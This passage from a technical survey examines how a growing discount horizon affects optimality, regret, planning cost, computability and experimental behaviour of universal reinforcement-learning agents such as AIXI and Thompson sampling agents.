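1. At each age t = 2ⁿ, from n = 2 onward, the agent starts going down.
2. Before each further step down, it quits with probability ln(n)/t. If it quits, it goes up until its age next doubles.
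3. If going down ever pays 1, it goes down for ever.

The agent completes the whole run with probability about (1 − ln(n)/t)^t, which is close to e^(−ln n) = 1/n. At age 1,024, for example, n is 10, so the agent has about a 10% chance of finishing and takes about 400 steps down on average. The sum of 1/n over all n is infinite and the attempts are independent, so with probability 1 the agent completes infinitely many runs and therefore opens any lock.

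The agent expects to take at most t/ln(n) more steps down in the current run, however long it has already been going down. Each of those steps carries less than 1/t of its remaining weight, so the rest of the test lowers its value by less than e/ln(n). Later tests lower it further, by at most about twice as much. In the plain world, the gap from the optimal value therefore tends to zero, and in a locked world the agent acts optimally once the lock is open. The policy is thus strongly optimal in all these worlds, while no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in all of them.

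The 2011 proof therefore doesn't carry over to randomised policies. Leike restricts the theorem to deterministic policies, but in a later discussion he omits the restriction and calls weak optimality impossible if the horizon grows linearly. That claim is too strong for this class of worlds. The check doesn't settle whether weak optimality is possible in the class of all computable environments, where an agent would have to choose among infinitely many tests and allow for chance events.

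The policy also has no practical use. The bound e/ln(n) falls to 1% of e only when n is about 10⁴³, at an age of 2 to the power of 10⁴³. Although the policy's value converges to the optimum, its average reward does not. Each completed run takes up half of the agent's life so far and leaves its average reward at least about e/2 below 1/2, and this happens repeatedly. The definitions of optimality allow this because a value is an expectation, and at every step of even the longest run the agent expects to stop soon.

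### From value to total reward

Leike and colleagues also ask when optimality in mean leads to good total reward. They measure this by regret, the expected undiscounted reward an agent loses over the first m steps by not following the best policy for those steps. If regret grows more slowly than m, the gap between the agent's expected average reward and the best possible average shrinks to zero.

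No agent can guarantee this if mistakes can be permanent, since one wrong action could then cost it reward at every later step.

Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is recoverable. This means that if one agent follows the worst possible policy up to step t and another acts optimally from the start, the difference between the best expected values they can still achieve from step t onward tends to zero as t grows. They prove that regret over the first m steps grows more slowly than m if the agent is optimal in mean, the environment is recoverable, and the discount has positive, decreasing weights and a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age.

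The conditions on the horizon conflict. Suppose an agent can always walk back from a bad room, which pays 0, to a good room, which pays 1, in ten steps. With γ = 0.95, those ten steps carry 40% of the remaining discount weight at every age, so even this harmless world isn't recoverable. Under geometric discounting, recoverability requires a world where recovery keeps getting faster, or one such as a bandit, where there is nothing to recover from. If the horizon grows without limit, by contrast, the ten steps' share of the remaining weight shrinks to zero. Leike and colleagues note that every finite Markov environment is then recoverable, even if the agent sees only part of its state, as long as some policy leads from any state to any other in finite expected time.

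If the horizon grows as fast as age, however, their proof breaks down. Suppose that from step t₀ onward, the expected discounted reward that the agent forgoes is always below a share ε of the remaining weight. Their bound on the regret at step m is then

t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) · Hₘ(ε)

The last term allows for an agent that is still working towards rewards that will arrive after step m. Dividing the bound by m gives a useful result only if Hₘ(ε)/m tends to zero. The table shows both sides of the problem at step 1,000,000, with ε = 0.01.

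| Discount | Value lost in a ten-step recovery | Last term as a share of m |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 40% | 0.009% |
| Square-root, e^(−√t)/√t | 0.5% | 0.94% |
| Quadratic, 1/(t(t+1)) | 0.001% | 10,100% |

Leike and colleagues give the square-root discount as an example that meets both needs. Its horizon grows without limit, so recovery loses little value, but it grows more slowly than age, which keeps the last term small.

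They add that with linear growth, the theorem itself can fail, because the agent might infinitely often spend a fixed fraction of its horizon exploring. For power discounts this worry turns out to be unfounded. The reason, which the paper doesn't give, is that recoverability also applies at step m + 1. The best value from there on hardly depends on what the agent did earlier, so an agent can't have much invested in rewards after step m. The discounted reward that it forgoes between t and m alone must then be small. If that amount is at most a share ε of the weight remaining at t, for every t from t₀ to m, the same calculation bounds the regret by

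t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1 + Γₘ₊₁/γₘ)

For the quadratic discount, Γₘ₊₁/γₘ is exactly m, so the regret is at most about t₀ + 2εm. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, regret grows more slowly than m. This also holds for every power discount, where the ratio is about m/(a − 1). For the near-harmonic discount the ratio is about m ln m, so the argument no longer shows that regret grows more slowly than m.

A quadratic Thompson agent therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class. It may still run infinitely many tests that each take up half of its life up to that point. But regret is an average over the agent's random choices, and the probability that the agent is in such a test at a given age tends to zero as the age grows.

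## What does a growing horizon cost in planning and computation?

The guarantees for BayesExp and Thompson sampling assume that the agent can instantly work out the best plan over its whole horizon. In practice, planning takes computing time, and a longer horizon usually takes more.

### The price of exact look-ahead

If an agent has two actions and two possible percepts (pairs of observation and reward), each step multiplies the number of possible futures by four, so a search m steps deep has 4^m endpoints. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) gives the same exponential formula for the running time and calls it unacceptable for all but tiny values of m.

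With a geometric discount of γ = 0.95, a search to the half-mass horizon is 14 steps deep and has 4^14 endpoints (about 270 million) at every age. A quadratic agent's search has 4^10 endpoints (about a million) at age 10, 4^20 (about a trillion) at age 20 and 4^100 (about 10⁶⁰) at age 100. Until age 14, the quadratic agent's search is smaller than the geometric agent's. After that, its computer would have to become four times as fast with every step to finish the search in the same time. Under the square-root discount, the search grows more slowly, by only about 1% per step at age 10,000, but by then it already has about 5 × 10⁸³ endpoints.

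Exact search is also impractical with a fixed horizon. To come within 1% of the best value, the geometric agent has to search 90 steps ahead, through a tree with about 10⁵⁴ endpoints.

Planners therefore sample possible futures. The 2010 paper introduces ρUCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search that simulates many futures and spends more simulations on actions that have done well so far. Once a simulation goes past the tree it has built, ρUCT picks actions at random until it reaches the planning horizon. A simulation of 100 steps takes only about seven times as much computation as one of 14 steps. But random play is as bad at finding long plans as exploration by coin flip, so the planner will probably miss a distant reward that depends on one particular sequence of actions unless earlier rewards guide the search toward it.

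### When the right action depends on age

Planning takes much less computation in a known Markov environment with a modest number of states, because many futures pass through the same state and the planner needs to evaluate that state only once per time step. The work grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially. Faster methods exist if the discount factor γ is constant. Tseng (1990), in *Solving H-Horizon, Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to Log(H)*, gives an approximate algorithm whose running time grows with the logarithm of the number of steps H and in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.9999 multiplies the second factor by 500.

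Gan and colleagues note that a constant factor also lets the agent use a static policy, which assigns one fixed action to each state. This is not generally true when the factor varies with time.

Suppose an agent is in a room where it can collect a reward of 0.4 at every step. It can also leave for no reward and return at the next step for a reward of 1. A geometric agent prefers the round trip if γ is above two-thirds and otherwise stays, whatever its age. A quadratic agent's best plan is to stay for its first four steps and make round trips from step 5 onward. At birth this plan is worth 0.41, compared with 0.40 for always staying and 0.31 for always making round trips. The room looks the same at step 4 and step 5, so the agent needs to know its age as well as its surroundings.

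The usual remedy is to make age part of the state. Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, does this to show that an optimal policy needs only the present state and the time, as long as the weights fall at least as fast as some geometric sequence. The planner may then have to store many more values. A world with 1,000 states needs 1,000 stored values under a geometric discount, but a billion if the planner stores a separate value for each state at each of a million ages.

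Even when the discount falls steadily, the optimal policy may never stop changing, unlike in the room. Carmon gives an example with weights of 0.45ⁿ, doubled at every sixth step. The agent repeatedly chooses between a two-step loop that gives a reward of 3 and a four-step loop that gives 4, and no policy that eventually settles on one loop is optimal. Alternating between the loops, so that the agent always receives the 4 on a doubled step, is worth 8.19, compared with 8.17 for always taking the long loop and 6.79 for always taking the short one.

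### Why value iteration slows down

Value iteration is the standard way to solve a known Markov environment. It starts with an arbitrary guess at each state's value and repeatedly replaces each guess with the best available sum of present reward and discounted next value. With γ = 0.95, each sweep reduces the largest error by at least 5%, so 90 sweeps reduce it to at most 1% of its original size. This guaranteed reduction makes the update a contraction, which ensures that the guesses converge to a single correct answer.

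Under the quadratic discount, the guaranteed reduction shrinks as the factor rises towards 1. It is a tenth at age 9 and a thousandth at age 999, so no fixed percentage holds at every age. The values also depend on age, so there is no single set of values to converge to. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, identify this loss of contraction as a main obstacle to using general discounts over an endless future. Their paper develops learning methods for agents that account for risk as well as average reward, but the obstacle is the same for an agent that considers only the average.

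The planner can still start at a distant date and work backwards. The error from guessing the values at that date is multiplied by the share of the remaining discount weight that lies beyond it, so the number of sweeps needed equals the ε-horizon. A quadratic agent aged 1,000 needs 99,000 sweeps for an error of 1%, compared with 90 for the geometric agent. However, a single backward pass from step 100,000 gives sufficiently accurate values for every age up to 1,000, and such a pass is feasible in a small, known world.

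Methods for learning with a variable discount often exclude growing horizons by assumption. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that versions of value iteration and Q-learning (a common method of learning action values from experience) converge when the discount factor varies with time. One condition is that the quasi-horizon never exceeds some fixed number. This rules out the quadratic discount over an endless future, but allows quadratic weights that stop at a chosen final step.

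Moghimi and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of neighbouring weights instead. With a cap of 0.999, the agent would follow the quadratic schedule until about age 2,000 and then discount geometrically. The cap restores the contraction but limits the half-mass horizon to 693 steps.

### Mixtures of geometric discounts

Another approach is to build the discount out of geometric ones. The quadratic weights are exactly a mixture of all geometric discounts between 0 and 1:

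1/(t(t+1)) = ∫₀¹ γᵗ⁻¹(1 − γ) dγ

A learning program can't handle infinitely many values of γ, but it can choose a few, learn a value function for each and add these up with suitable weights. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* used this method in 2019 to approximate hyperbolic discounting.

A finite mixture can't reproduce a horizon that grows without limit. The share of weight remaining after h steps is an average of γᵢʰ over the factors in the mixture. If all the mixing weights are positive, this average can't exceed the value for the largest factor, so the mixture's horizon is never longer than that factor's alone. The smaller factors also contribute relatively less as the agent ages. After 100 steps, the contribution of γ = 0.85 has shrunk by a factor of about 67,000 relative to that of γ = 0.95. Moghimi and colleagues point out that the one-step factor therefore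 converges to the largest γ in the mixture.

The table shows the half-mass horizons of the quadratic discount and of an approximation to it that uses ten factors, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1.

| Age | Quadratic | Ten-factor mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 14 |

The approximation is good up to about age 10 and useless by age 100. Adding a factor of 0.9999 would extend its range to ages in the thousands, but any finite list of factors has a largest one, so the approximation would still fail at some later age. For Moghimi and colleagues this limit is an advantage, because a discount factor that settles below 1 keeps the problem well behaved over an infinite future.

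*Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proves that, with finitely many states and actions, a sum of rewards discounted geometrically with different discount factors always has an optimal policy that stops changing after some finite time. Carmon explains that from some point on, every action must be optimal for the largest factor alone, and the smaller factors only break ties. The agent therefore eventually acts like an ordinary geometric agent with the largest factor.

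### Does an endless horizon make AIXI harder to compute?

No program can compute AIXI, but incomputable problems differ in how far they are from being computable. Leike and Hutter (2015) measure this with the arithmetical hierarchy in *On the Computability of AIXI*. At level 1, a program gives the answer and stops. At level 2, called limit computability, a program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has done so. Higher levels require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop.

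Their results assume finitely many actions and percepts. The only conditions on the discount are that it is summable and that a program can approximate its weights from below ("lower semicomputable"). The quadratic discount and Hutter's universal discount both meet these conditions. The table gives the highest level that each agent can require.

| Agent | Fixed lifetime, optimal | Fixed lifetime, within ε | Endless discounted future, optimal | Endless discounted future, within ε |
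|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original value | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI, recursive value | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent that knows its environment | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Exact optimality adds a level of incomputability because the agent has to recognise when two actions are equally good, and no finite calculation can confirm that two real numbers are equal. With the original definition of value, an endless future adds another level. That definition counts only rewards in futures that go on forever, but AIXI's mixture includes programs that may stop producing percepts. An agent using it would prefer a total reward of 0.01 in a world that continues forever to a reward of 1 just before the world ends.

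The recursive definition counts every reward the agent receives, whether or not the world continues. Because rewards are never negative, adding future steps never lowers the total, so a program can approximate it from below. This removes the extra level, making an agent within ε of optimal limit computable even with an endless future. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) later showed that the recursive value is a special case of a more general method that treats the missing probability as ignorance instead of death.

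How fast the horizon grows affects these levels only for the agent that knows its environment, where Leike and Hutter also require a computable discount. Their proof cuts the calculation off at the ε/2-horizon, so a program has to be able to find that horizon. It can do so for the quadratic discount but not for the universal one. A computable calculation can still be very slow, since even a search with 10⁶⁰ endpoints is at level 1.

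### Experiments with growing horizons

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presented a browser-based platform for running approximations of AIXI and related agents in small simulated worlds, mostly grids. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) added arbitrary discounts to the platform. The agent in this second paper knew its environment from the start, so the experiment tested planning, not learning.

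The environment was a chain of states with two actions. One always gave a reward of 4 and returned the agent to the start. The other gave no reward until the agent had taken it six times in a row, when it gave 1,000. Over 200 steps, an agent that always took the small reward received a total of 792, and one that always went for the large reward received 33,000.

Lamont and colleagues tested power discounting with weights of t^(−1.01), using the ρUCT planner with a depth of 7 steps and 100,000 simulations per decision. For about the first 100 steps, the agent took only the small reward. It then began to collect the large reward as well, with shorter and shorter stays at the small one, and finally went only for the large one. Its total reward was 15,412, which corresponds to 15 large rewards and 103 small ones. They saw this as a clear demonstration of a growing effective horizon.

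The discount can't be the whole explanation, though. At step 1, a reward of 1,000 on the sixth step has a discounted value of about 164, while six small rewards together are worth about 10, so an exact planner would have pursued the large reward from the start. With an exponent of 1.01, the half-mass horizon is about 10³⁰ steps at step 1, but the planner looked only 7 steps ahead at every age.

The planner is a more likely cause. It scores each action by its estimated value plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Lamont and colleagues didn't divide values by the tail sum, so the values shrank as the agent aged while the bonus stayed the same. By their formula, if the first action towards the large reward has earned nothing in simulation so far, the planner tries it about five times in 100,000 simulations at step 1, but thousands of times at step 100. An older agent is therefore much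 more likely to discover the large reward. This rough calculation doesn't explain why the change took as long as 100 steps.

The planner was also unreliable under geometric discounting. At γ = 0.5, the first large reward is worth about 31, compared with 8 for an endless series of small ones, yet the agent switched erratically between them. It took only the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less and pursued the large one when γ was 0.6 or more.

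Lamont and colleagues also tried hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward d steps from the agent's current step by 1/(1 + κd). At κ = 1.8, the agent planned to take one more small reward and then set off for the large one. It made the same plan at all 200 steps, so it never set off. Lamont and colleagues write in the full paper that the agent was far-sighted for larger κ, but in a short conference version they write that it was far-sighted for smaller κ. The conference version makes more sense because a larger κ discounts delayed rewards more heavily. They did not detect the agent breaking its plans under geometric or power discounting.

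Chen and Allen later tested learning agents in a gridworld whose rules change over time. Their versions of Q-learning found the best routes under several reward and discount schemes, while ordinary Q-learning failed.

Moghimi and colleagues worked on a larger scale, using 50 Atari video games to compare two agents that approximated hyperbolic discounting with a finite mixture. The first measured time from the start of the game, so it became more patient as the game went on. The second restarted its discount at every step, like the agent in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. After 40 million frames of training, the first agent did better in 39 of the 50 games, with a mean improvement of 40% and a median of 18%. It also did considerably better than a version of the second agent that was given the time, so access to a clock doesn't account for the difference. The result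 supports tying weights to fixed dates, but because both agents used finite mixtures, neither had a horizon that could keep growing.
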